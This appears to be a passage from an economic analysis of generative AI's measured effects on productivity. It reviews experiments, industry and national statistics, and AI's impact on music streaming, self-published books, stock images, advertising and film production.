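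If AI's yearly gain eventually levels off, a two-year delay causes a one-time loss of twice that gain. With Acemoglu's forecast of 0.66 per cent of GDP, the loss is 1.3 per cent of one year's GDP, or about $400 billion for the United States. With Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 per cent, it is about $4 trillion. The two-year figure is a guess, and the calculation doesn't account for people valuing earlier gains more than later ones.

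Even those sums are too much to credit to games alone, because the advance of 2012 also needed a large collection of labelled pictures, better training methods and factories that could make advanced chips. If the lack of any one of these four would have caused the same two-year delay, crediting each with the full amount would count the gain four times. An equal split gives games a quarter, or between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The upper figure exceeds the annual value added of the whole American creative sector. But if AI's gain lasts for 30 years, two years' gain is only about 7 per cent of the total, and games' quarter share is less than 2 per cent.

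Cinema had no comparable effect on other industries, so games may be an exception. AI-made entertainment could repeat the effect of games only if audiences paid for something that other industries need but would not finance themselves. Chips no longer fit that description, because companies now buy them in huge numbers for every kind of AI. Video models that learn how objects move might be a better candidate, since they could help robots handle objects, but robot makers also have good reason to pay for that research.

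## What AI has added to productivity so far, by task and by industry

Experiments commonly find that AI makes people 15 to 50 per cent more productive at specific tasks. Much less of that gain has appeared in finished products, company accounts or national statistics, and in 2026 economists still disagreed about whether AI had measurably raised American productivity. The evidence covers output and working time, so it leaves out any benefit people get from AI in their leisure time.

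### Experiments on single tasks

Programmers were among the first heavy users of generative AI, and studies of them show how much its effect depends on the task. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) tested how quickly developers could build a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, finished 55.8 per cent faster than those without it.

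Gains were smaller in everyday programming jobs. Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), an economist's running review of the research, describes three randomised trials by Cui and colleagues with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an AI tool completed 26 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review), but their code failed more often when they tried to build a working program from it.

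METR got the opposite result in a study of 16 experienced developers, who did 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. They used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but their misjudgement is a reason for caution about surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

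Results for other kinds of work in Imas's review vary just as widely:

| Work | Design | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms in Sweden | Trial with 105,934 women, assigned at random | 44% fewer readings by radiologists, 29% more cancers found |
| Customer support at a software firm | Gradual introduction among 5,172 agents | About 15% more problems solved per hour |
| Management consulting | Experiment with 758 consultants | 25% faster on suitable tasks, 19 percentage points worse on an unsuitable one |
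| Running a small business in Kenya | Five-month trial with 640 owners | No clear average effect on revenue or profit |

The Swedish trial used specialised scan-reading software, not a chatbot. People who expect diffuse gains from AI have this sort of improvement in mind, and few patients would notice that one radiologist had read their scan instead of two.

The Kenyan trial is the only one in the table that measured the results of whole businesses. Owners who were already doing well gained about 15 per cent from an AI adviser, while those who were struggling did 8 to 10 per cent worse. Good advice about one decision may not help a business much if the owner cannot tell which advice to follow.

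Working faster with AI can also mean learning less, which a short experiment misses. Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who used AI finished only about two minutes sooner and scored 50 per cent on a later quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without it.

### From lines of code to finished software

Software is a good place to look for lost gains because programmers leave a record of every stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. (A comparison with non-users in the same week would have been unreliable, since many of them were probably using AI privately.)

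The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned job. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
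| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A developer with all three tools therefore makes 180 per cent more commits but only 30 per cent more releases. This contrast somewhat exaggerates the loss between commit and release. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents cannot release software themselves. The 30 per cent comes from the two earlier generations of tools, which together raised commits by 140 per cent, so most of the gain is still lost before release.

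Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the people who still have to review, test and publish the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for extra reviewing. For two equally important stages, the standard formula with that elasticity is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

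If code and review both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises output by 26 per cent, and adding more code beyond that raises it by almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti describe this weak-links problem for the whole economy. The estimated elasticity of 0.25 is half what Korinek and colleagues assume between tasks.

More of the gain disappears once software reaches the public. Since mid-2025, new apps have appeared much faster on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and somewhat faster on Google Play. But total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied, and a growing share of new apps found almost no audience. Total use may still rise, since people need time to discover new software, and it should eventually do so if the extra apps include many unexpected hits like those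 Aguiar and Waldfogel found in music.

The marketplaces exclude software that firms write for their own use. When a bank's programmers automate mortgage processing, the gain appears in the bank's productivity but not in app store data. Evidence from released apps may therefore miss much of what AI programming tools contribute to ordinary businesses.

### Hours saved and what firms report

Surveys are the quickest way to extend estimates from single tasks to a person's whole job. In a representative American survey from 2024 by Bick, Blandin and Deming, people who used generative AI at work said it saved them 5 or 6 per cent of their working hours. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4 per cent, or just under seven minutes in an eight-hour day. In 2025 the St. Louis Fed used similar time savings to estimate that AI had raised labour productivity by at most 1.1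 to 1.3 per cent since ChatGPT came out.

That estimate is probably too high. Developers in METR's study thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and workers who do save seven minutes may not spend them working.

Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish government data to a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI. They found that two years after ChatGPT's release, AI had had no detectable effect on these workers' earnings, wages or recorded hours, and their estimates rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. However, workers can produce more without earning more or working fewer hours, so the finding limits AI's effect on the labour market more tightly than its effect on output.

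Firms' own reports of AI's effect on productivity range from almost nothing to a substantial gain. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, but over 80 per cent reported no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate from data on more than 12,000 European firms that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent. Their data run from 2019 to 2024, so much of that gain may come from older kinds of AI.

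An American survey of nearly 750 finance chiefs suggests that the gains are spread across industries. Their answers imply that AI raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 per cent in finance and high-skill services, and by about 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. If these figures are right, one year's gain was already close to the 0.66 per cent that Acemoglu forecast for a decade. The two are not quite comparable, because his figure is for total factor productivity (TFP) rather than labour productivity, and because the finance chiefs thought their firms had gained considerably more than their revenue showed.

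### The rise in national productivity

American labour productivity has grown faster since 2022 than it did in the 2010s, but estimates of how much faster depend on the dates and data. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (2026), by Çakır Melek and Miller of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports one of the largest increases. Chad Syverson, a co-author of the J-curve study, gives a smaller one in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group. The other estimates in the table come from *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, and from Brynjolfsson, whose estimate appears in Ma's *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026).

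| Estimate | Earlier growth per year | Recent growth per year | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çakır Melek and Miller | 1.2% (2010–19) | 2.5% (mid-2022 to mid-2025) | 1.3 |
| Brynjolfsson | 1.4% (past decade) | 2.7% (2025 only) | 1.3 |
| CSIS | 1.3% (2013–19) | 2.4% (since 2022) | 1.1 |
| Syverson | 1.5% (2010s) | 2.2% (since mid-2022) | 0.7 |

AI is unlikely to have started the speedup in productivity growth. Syverson points out that it began while spending on AI was still small and Americans were changing jobs and founding businesses at an unusual rate. AI could have begun to contribute later.

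The surveys of hours saved give a rough idea of how much AI could have contributed. From mid-2022 to mid-2025, an extra 1.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year adds up to about 3.6 per cent, and an extra 0.7 points to about 1.9 per cent. If workers had turned all the time they saved into output, the St. Louis Fed's 1.1 to 1.3 per cent would account for between a third and two-thirds of the improvement. The true share is probably smaller, for the reasons already given.

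More recent figures are good but not exceptional. US output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent within the quarter, but at only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing. In Britain, output per hour rose by 2.5 per cent over the year, according to McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles's *Q3 2026*. The British annual rate is volatile, having dropped from 4.1 to 1.6 per cent in a single quarter the year before, so it is very weak evidence of AI's effect.

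Total factor productivity (TFP) provides weaker evidence of a technology boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows that TFP grew by 0.8 per cent in 2025 and that growth had slowed in each of the last two years. A measure that also allows for how hard firms work their existing staff and machines grew by 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy had entered a long period of fast productivity growth. At the end of 2025, the probability was 57 per cent based on labour productivity but 21 per cent based on total factor productivity. The bank's economists think workers have more and better equipment, including AI systems, but that the economy has not yet become much more efficient overall. They add that the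 same model, given only the data up to 1997, would not have clearly identified the computer boom either.

Philip Luck, writing for CSIS, offers a less hopeful explanation. He thinks that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since been shedding them, which would raise output per hour for a few years without any new technology. Output has grown at about the same pace as before the pandemic, while hours worked have grown much more slowly. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 per cent a year to about 5.

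Luck also finds that firms' capital has grown more slowly than before the pandemic. This finding and the San Francisco Fed's account can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If hours worked barely grow, each worker still ends up with more equipment even when firms add equipment more slowly.

National totals cannot show which explanation is right, because a firm that uses AI instead of hiring looks the same in them as a firm that is cutting surplus staff. Brynjolfsson based his case for an AI take-off partly on a revision that cut the number of jobs created in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 in a growing economy, but Luck's explanation would also predict weak job growth in a growing economy.

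### Which industries sped up

If AI were behind the national improvement in productivity, industries that use it more should have improved more. Syverson lists information, finance and professional services as the heaviest users, and mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants as the lightest. The three main comparisons of industries all use official data, and none finds a strong link between AI use and the national improvement.

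Çakır Melek and Miller used a version of the Harberger diagram to measure how widely productivity growth was spread across industries. They ranked industries from the smallest contribution to the largest, starting with those that reduced national productivity growth, and added up the contributions. Between mid-2022 and mid-2025, the running total stayed below zero until it covered industries producing 64 per cent of the economy's value added, so the remaining 36 per cent accounted for all the net growth. Growth was faster in this period than in the 2010s, but also more concentrated.

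As with McKinsey's six industries in the 1990s, this is a net figure. Many industries in the first 64 per cent improved, but their gains only offset others' losses. Because the curve ranks industries by contribution, one as small as film would never appear among the leaders.

The four largest contributors were retail trade, information, professional and technical services, and real estate. The same four led in the 2010s, and their contributions nearly doubled on average. Harberger found less continuity in earlier periods. These industries' lead predates generative AI, which counts against giving AI most of the credit.

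Labour productivity tended to grow about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. But differences in AI use account for only 19 per cent of the differences in growth, and well-run industries may both adopt AI early and improve quickly for other reasons.

The relationship with AI use almost disappears for industries' contributions to national growth, which also depend on industry size. Ten percentage points more AI use went with a rise of only 0.04 of a percentage point in an industry's contribution, and AI use accounts for less than 3 per cent of the differences between industries. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although a smaller share of manufacturers use AI.

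Syverson made a similar comparison over a longer period, comparing each sector's contribution in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. Sectors that used more AI improved more, but the correlation is weak enough to be chance, mainly because retail trade uses little AI and its productivity sped up a great deal. The correlation more than doubles without retail, but Syverson rightly calls leaving it out "thin statistical ice", since retail was also central to the 1990s boom and nobody would have excluded it then.

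Mining is among the lightest users of AI, yet it had one of the largest increases in total factor productivity of any major industry between 2019 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity increased in 12 out of 21 major industries* (2026).

CSIS tested six measures of AI exposure, one of them based on about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries cut hours after 2022 or which became more productive. A measure of how many surplus workers each industry had kept through 2021 did predict the cuts in hours, even with the AI measures included in the same calculation.

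This is the best evidence that much of the increase had nothing to do with AI, at least at first. But the industry productivity figures stop in 2024, before AI agents were widely used. Surplus workers from 2021 should also have run out by now, yet output per hour was still growing by 2.1 per cent a year in late 2026. That is slower than in the preceding years but faster than before the pandemic, and Luck's explanation can account for less of this growth the longer it lasts.

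### Most of "publishing" is software

Çakır Melek and Miller found that contributions to productivity growth within the information sector had shifted from broadcasting and telecoms towards data processing and publishing. Official statistics count software companies as publishers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) shows that they dominate the figures, so the rise of publishing does not necessarily mean that AI was transforming books and magazines.

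| Industry | Jobs in 2025 | Growth in output per hour, 2025 | Long-run average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software publishers | 655,000 | 12.9% | 9.7% |
| Newspaper, magazine, book and directory publishers | 229,500 | −2.1% | 0.3% |
| Radio and television broadcasting | 190,200 | 5.8% | 2.9% |
| Cable and other subscription programming | 52,100 | −1.0% | 4.3% |

Software accounts for 74 per cent of publishing jobs and, judging by the growth rates, probably close to 80 per cent of output. In 2025, software output rose by 12.1 per cent while output in the rest of publishing fell by 5 per cent, so all of publishing's 8.8 per cent growth came from software. Some of that software is video games, which belong to the creative sector, but the bureau gives no separate figure for them.

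The creative industries in the table had no common pattern. Broadcasters produced more with slightly more labour. Cable programmers increased their output by 11.2 per cent but their hours by 12.3 per cent, so their productivity fell. Newspapers' output per hour rose by 4.4 per cent, but only because they cut hours faster than their output shrank.

Even in software, the effect of AI on productivity is hard to see. The industry's productivity grew by 12.9 per cent in one year but by only 4 per cent in 2024. The average for the two years was about 8.4 per cent, below the industry's long-run average of 9.7 per cent.

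Output per worker in the information sector as a whole rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.17 per cent across the economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector's growth had averaged 7.68 per cent a year since 2010.

At 5.6 per cent of GDP, the information sector would have contributed about 0.77 of a percentage point, or roughly a third of the national increase. This strongly supports the view that a few industries matter most, but the same calculation for the whole period since 2010, using the same weight, also gives about a third. The sector has long contributed an outsized share of growth, and the rest of the economy has sped up along with it.

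If AI caused all the growth above the sector's usual rate, it added about 0.34 percentage points to national productivity growth that year. That is more than the peak contribution Arnon forecasts for AI across all industries, although his forecast is for total factor productivity. Some of the growth must come from the new data centres, which raise output per worker because they have a lot of expensive equipment and few workers.

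Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, does credit AI. Ma reports his argument that technology companies first cut staff because they had hired too many people during the pandemic, but kept cutting while demand for their products boomed. This suggests that Luck's explanation fits the first cuts and that AI may explain the later ones.

### How much AI use is creative

Many people use AI for creative purposes, but these uses appear to be a small part of the total. In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, far fewer users reported using AI for multimedia than for information, guidance or writing. If people used AI equally often for each purpose they reported, multimedia would make up about 14 per cent of use across these four purposes and self-expression. Its share would be smaller if technical help and other purposes were included.

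This estimate is rough because it counts someone who made one birthday card the same as someone who makes pictures every day. It leaves out stories and poems, which count as writing along with emails and reports. It also doesn't separate out creative use for work, such as a designer's product photographs, which belongs with the diffuse gains.

Imas's review covers experiments on AI in creative work inside other firms. In one, Ju and Aral had 2,310 people make advertisements, either with another person or with an AI. People paired with an AI produced 73 per cent more advertising text per worker. Because each of those pairs had one worker instead of two, this implies that they made slightly less text in total than pairs of people did. Pairs of people also made better images.

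Fang and colleagues ran seven experiments in online retail between autumn 2023 and summer 2024. Chatbots that answered customers' questions raised sales by 16 per cent, about eight times the 2 per cent increase from AI-written product descriptions, which are closer to creative content. Some of the extra sales presumably came at the expense of other shops, so neither figure measures the gain to the whole economy.

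## What AI has changed so far in film, music, books and images

AI has multiplied the number of songs, books and pictures on sale, but it has had much less effect on what people listen to and read. The number of new works is therefore a poor measure of the economic gain. Sales, production costs and earnings are better measures, and they have changed differently in each market.

### Songs that few people hear

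Deezer, a French music streaming service, uses software to detect tracks that are entirely AI-generated. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), it was receiving nearly 90,000 of them a day by October 2026, and on peak days they made up more than half of all new tracks. Yet they accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams.

Many of those streams had no listener. Streaming services generally share out revenue according to how often each song is played, so a fraudster can upload thousands of AI tracks, have software play them around the clock and collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of AI tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that still held in late 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. Deezer doesn't pay for the fraudulent streams it catches, and any it misses take income from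 musicians.

Comparing uploads with streams makes AI songs look somewhat less popular than they are. Uploads are all new, but people spend much of their listening time on older songs. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. A fairer comparison would be with other new, unpromoted tracks, most of which probably find few listeners too. The figures also leave out songs that musicians made partly with AI.

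*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. These people may still listen to very little AI music, since one track is only 0.2 per cent of a library of 500.

A study for CISAC, which represents organisations that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, estimated that AI could put nearly a quarter of creators' revenue at risk by 2028. For streaming alone to put that much at risk, AI's share of plays on Deezer would have to rise at least eightfold in about two years. Musicians could also lose income from other sources, such as background music for shops and advertisements.

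### Three times as many books

Books offer better evidence of what the extra works are worth, because Amazon shows how many readers have rated each one. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of new e-books there rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. (Waldfogel also co-wrote the study of unexpected hits in music.)

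Some of the new books have almost no readers. One author had 456 titles in the data, which had 37 ratings in total. In the genres that Reimers and Waldfogel covered in full, the tenth most prolific author of 2025 released more than 100 books. The tenth-ranked author in a typical year from 2015 to 2022 released about 20.

Reimers and Waldfogel measured a book's quality by its number of ratings, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. This actually measures popularity, and only roughly for recent books. The measure's correlation with sales is nearly 0.4 a month after publication and reaches 0.6 after about seven months.

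Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) reports the results of running AI detection software on more than 50,000 books. The software detected AI text in almost no books released up to 2022, but in 30 per cent of those from 2023, 45 per cent from 2024 and more than 60 per cent from 2025. Books with AI text had fewer readers and lower star ratings, although the gap in readership narrowed considerably between 2023 and 2025.

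The average new book has become less popular, but readers can still be better off because they don't choose books at random. Suppose a genre gets 100 new books a month, of which 20 are good. If the number of new books triples and only one in ten is good, the share of good books halves, but readers have 30 good books to choose from instead of 20.

On Amazon, the month's top 100 new books in each category are about as popular as before, but the next thousand are more popular. So far, AI seems to have added moderately popular books without making the biggest successes any bigger. This is a smaller gain than the theory of unexpected hits suggests.

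To estimate what readers gained, Reimers and Waldfogel used a model of how people choose between products. In its simplest form, consumer surplus is proportional to:

log(1 + e^δ₁ + e^δ₂ + … + e^δₙ)

Here δ₁ is the appeal of the first book, δ₂ is the appeal of the second, and so on. A book's readership is proportional to its term in the sum, so one book with 1,000 readers adds as much as 1,000 books with one reader each. By this measure, the author with 456 titles contributed little more than a single unpopular book. Reimers and Waldfogel used a more elaborate version that treats books as closer substitutes for each other than for other pastimes.

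Reimers and Waldfogel have lowered their estimates of how much AI adds to the consumer surplus from books. In January 2026 they thought AI could eventually raise it by a quarter to a half. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary from May 2026, gives much smaller figures. Surplus would have fallen by 13 per cent if average quality had dropped to its AI-era level and the number of books had not increased. The extra releases turned that loss into a gain of about 5 per cent, or about 10 per cent at the peak rate of release. In their most recent abstract, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus by 7 per cent in 2025.

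The first figure is for the long run and the last is for one year, so the figures don't all measure the same thing. Still, a gain of 5 to 10 per cent is easier to believe than one of 50 per cent, because the most popular books have not improved.

### What AI novels earn

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) used sales data instead of ratings in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels, in genres such as romance and crime, that came out between January 2023 and March 2026. The table covers sales up to 90 days after release.

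| Share of text detected as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

An AI-heavy book, in the bottom row, earned about half as much on average as a book with no AI text, which is far better than AI songs have done on Deezer. Such books' share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026. The best-selling one earned $643,000 before Amazon's commission.

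Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI is diluting the market because the supply of new books is growing faster than spending on them. In their sample, the number of titles that sold in a given quarter grew 19-fold over three years, while quarterly revenue grew only ninefold. These multiples are less striking than they look because the sample starts with books released in January 2023 and adds later releases, so the catalogue would have grown 13-fold even if authors had released the same number every quarter. Older books, which tend to sell slowly, would also have made up a growing share of it.

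Their comparison of books over the same period after release avoids this problem. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in all but fantasy and horror, the genre where AI text appeared last and was least common. That fits the dilution argument, but eight genres is a small sample, and revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI was already spreading, before it fell.

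This can be true alongside Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that AI had not displaced authors who were already publishing before it arrived, because an author can keep releasing books while earning less from each. Subscriptions make lower earnings per book more likely. Members of Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's book subscription, pay a flat fee, so an extra book may leave total spending unchanged and divide it among more authors. In that case measured output hardly changes, although readers may benefit from the wider choice.

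How much readers benefit depends on how different the new books are from existing ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for rare phrases that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large sample of web text. Successful AI-heavy books contained more of these phrases than successful books without AI text. This suggests some of the AI-heavy books are close substitutes for novels readers already had, which would keep the gain in consumer surplus small.

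### Stock images and their buyers

In December 2022 a large stock-image marketplace announced that it would let artists sell AI-generated images if they labelled them. It kept the images out of some parts of the market, and *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) uses those parts as a comparison group. The table shows the estimated effect of admitting AI images.

| | All images | Images made without AI |
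|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

An earlier version of the study, which Savchuk describes, found a smaller increase in images (78 per cent) and a 23 per cent fall in the number of artists working without AI. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but both versions show many of these artists leaving.

The average quality of images rose by 10 per cent overall and by 2 per cent among those made without AI. Goldberg takes this as a sign that the weaker artists left. AI images also tended to resemble one another, which limits how much they add to buyers' choice. Some of the extra sales may have come from other marketplaces, so the whole image market probably grew by less than 82 per cent.

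Together, these estimates imply that AI images made up about 64 per cent of new images and 60 per cent of sales. This is a rough calculation, but buyers seem to have accepted AI images far more readily than listeners accepted AI songs:

| Market | AI's share of new works | AI's share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Songs on Deezer | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% of streams, many of them fraudulent |
| Self-published genre novels | 20% | 12% of copies sold |
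| Stock images, where the marketplace allows AI | About 64% | About 60% of sales |

One likely reason is that most stock images go to businesses, which need a picture for a web page or a brochure and rarely care who made it. Music listeners, by contrast, often follow particular singers. Readers of genre fiction are in between, since they have favourite authors but also come back for familiar plots. If this explanation is right, AI has gained the most ground where content is an input for other firms, and the benefit should be counted among AI's diffuse gains rather than as a gain in entertainment.

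Faster production may also mean worse pictures. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, gave professional illustrators AI assistance. It sped up the early stages of their work but made further effort less rewarding, and a significant number chose to finish sooner and accept lower quality. Counting finished pictures per hour would therefore overstate the gain, though finishing sooner may be sensible when a client needs only an adequate picture.

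### Cheaper advertisements

Advertisers took up generative AI early. *AI and the creative industries* (Davies, Siddique and colleagues, 2025), a Netflix-funded report from the Growth Lab at the London School of Economics, cites a 2024 survey in which 71 per cent of marketers used generative AI at least once a week. Coca-Cola and Toys R Us have both released AI-generated advertisements.

How much the economy gains from using AI to make advertisements depends on what firms do with the savings. Suppose two pizza chains each spend $1 million a year on making advertisements, and AI halves the cost. If both make the same number as before, they free $1 million between them for other uses. If each instead makes twice as many to stop the other from taking its customers, they may sell no more pizza than before. In that case, the advertising industry's output doubles, but the only real gain is any information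 in the extra advertisements that people wanted.

Advertising also pays for free entertainment, so advertisements that are cheaper to make could indirectly fund more programmes and songs, but only if firms used the savings to buy airtime or space beside the content.

### Production savings in film and television

Film companies have used AI mostly to help make conventional programmes. By July 2026, Netflix had used generative AI in about 300 titles that year, according to Film Stories' *Netflix has used generative AI in around 300 of its films*. It used AI for scenes including larger crowds, historical battles and wide shots that establish a setting, mostly in post-production, after filming.

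Netflix's most specific claim about savings concerns *The American Experiment*, a documentary series with 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage. The National CIO Review's *Netflix Uses AI to Increase Output and Cut Production Time* reports that managers said this footage took half the time and money of earlier methods. Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026) reports the claim alongside projected content costs of $20 billion. If the footage would otherwise have cost $100,000 a minute, which is a guess, Netflix saved $850,000, or about 0.004 per cent of those costs.

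The figures for the documentary are a company's unaudited account of its own work. Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) also forecasts an operating margin of 31.5 per cent in 2026, up from 29.5 per cent in 2025. Subscription prices, advertising sales and many other factors affect that margin, so it cannot show how much AI saved.

Other claims are more dramatic but no better documented. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, said in 2025 that AI had made one effects sequence in the Argentine series *The Eternaut* ten times faster to complete. Studio executives quoted in McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production* expect efficiency gains of up to 80 or 90 per cent in visual effects and 3D models.

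Estimates for whole films are much lower. Davies and colleagues cite 2024 research estimating that AI in visual effects saves 10 to 15 per cent of a film's production time. Effects work itself could still be 80 to 90 per cent quicker if it previously took up between an eighth and a sixth of the schedule and everything else takes as long as before.

The report also describes K&K Design, a Japanese animation studio whose animators say AI has cut a week of drawing to four or five hours. AI draws the "in-between" frames that link a character's main poses, and people refine the results. A 20-minute episode needs 3,000 to 4,000 drawings, so the saving could be large in animation. But the report's examples may not be typical, because much of its evidence comes from companies that make or use the tools, and Netflix, which paid for the report, has an interest in favourable findings.

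Film companies may not pass the savings on as lower prices. Amazon's studio is putting its savings back into production, according to Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026), and Netflix expects its savings to pay for more programmes. An executive in McKinsey's article said that when effects get cheaper, "the movie doesn't get cheaper", because studios spend the difference making it look better.

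Davies and colleagues show that the number of effects artists credited on the highest-budget films rose sharply after digital effects arrived in the early 1990s. If AI follows this pattern, the film industry's spending could stay the same while viewers get more programmes or better-looking ones. As with early cinema, the improvement might not show up in output statistics. Viewers would gain consumer surplus, but perhaps not much, because better visuals do little to improve a dull story.

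Netflix bought InterPositive, the actor Ben Affleck's AI film technology company, in March 2026, reportedly for up to $600 million. In June, Google DeepMind invested about $75 million in the studio A24, according to The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era*. Netflix's purchase does not imply that it expects AI to transform filmmaking, because it could recover $600 million in ten years, ignoring interest, by saving 0.3 per cent of a $20 billion budget each year.

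Studios may be using AI more than they publicly admit. The Economist quotes Peter Woodbridge, who has written a book on AI and entertainment, as saying that many have a "don't ask, don't tell" approach. Public examples could also overstate the typical saving if companies publicise only their successes.

Evidence on video games is weaker still, although games earned about $184 billion worldwide in 2024, more than film and music combined. Davies and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of managers in which nearly 90 per cent of games companies had adopted or were adopting generative AI. In a later survey, only 36 per cent of developers reported using it. Neither survey measured what the companies saved or whether players enjoyed the games more.

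### Audience resistance

The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer in 2026. Wendel reports that 80 per cent wanted labels on AI music and 69 per cent thought that fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. Among streaming users, 41 per cent would like to filter it out altogether, down from 45 per cent the year before. But 61 per cent would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

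In Brazil, 61 per cent of respondents agreed that AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35 per cent across all eight countries surveyed. In the United States, agreement fell by 17 percentage points in a year to 37 per cent.

People objected less when AI did less of the work. Some 54 per cent thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a whole track with little human involvement, while 45 per cent found it acceptable for the artist to use AI in producing, mixing or mastering. Film audiences may make a similar distinction. Duke University's account of AI in post-production describes the public as wary of the technology, especially when it generates things that people would otherwise have made.

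Much of the resistance seems to depend on knowing that AI made the work. In Deezer's 2025 survey, respondents heard two AI songs and one by human musicians, and 97 per cent could not tell which were which. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, about one person in eight would have passed by tossing a coin for each song. The respondents did worse, perhaps because they expected most of the songs to be human. Whoever runs such a test chooses the songs, so the result doesn't show that a typical AI song is as good as a typical human one.

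Deezer has a commercial interest in these results because it licenses its detection software to other companies. But publishers also act as if AI authorship matters to buyers. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an outside analysis found it was largely AI-generated. None of the self-published novels in their sample disclosed whether AI had written any of the text.

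When readers don't know that a book is AI-generated, their gain from it is harder to estimate. Reimers and Waldfogel infer a book's value from how many people read it. A reader who would have refused an AI book, but bought one without knowing, counts as much as a reader who would have bought it anyway, so the 7 per cent gain could be too high. Labels would help to show what people want when they know which works are AI-generated. The stock image marketplace required labels and still sold many AI images.

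### Why revenue is a poor measure

Revenue is one way to compare creative uses of AI with others. In late 2025 Suno, which makes a popular song generator, reported revenue of about $200 million a year. At about the same time, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Both figures are now a year old, and revenue doesn't measure how much good a product did.

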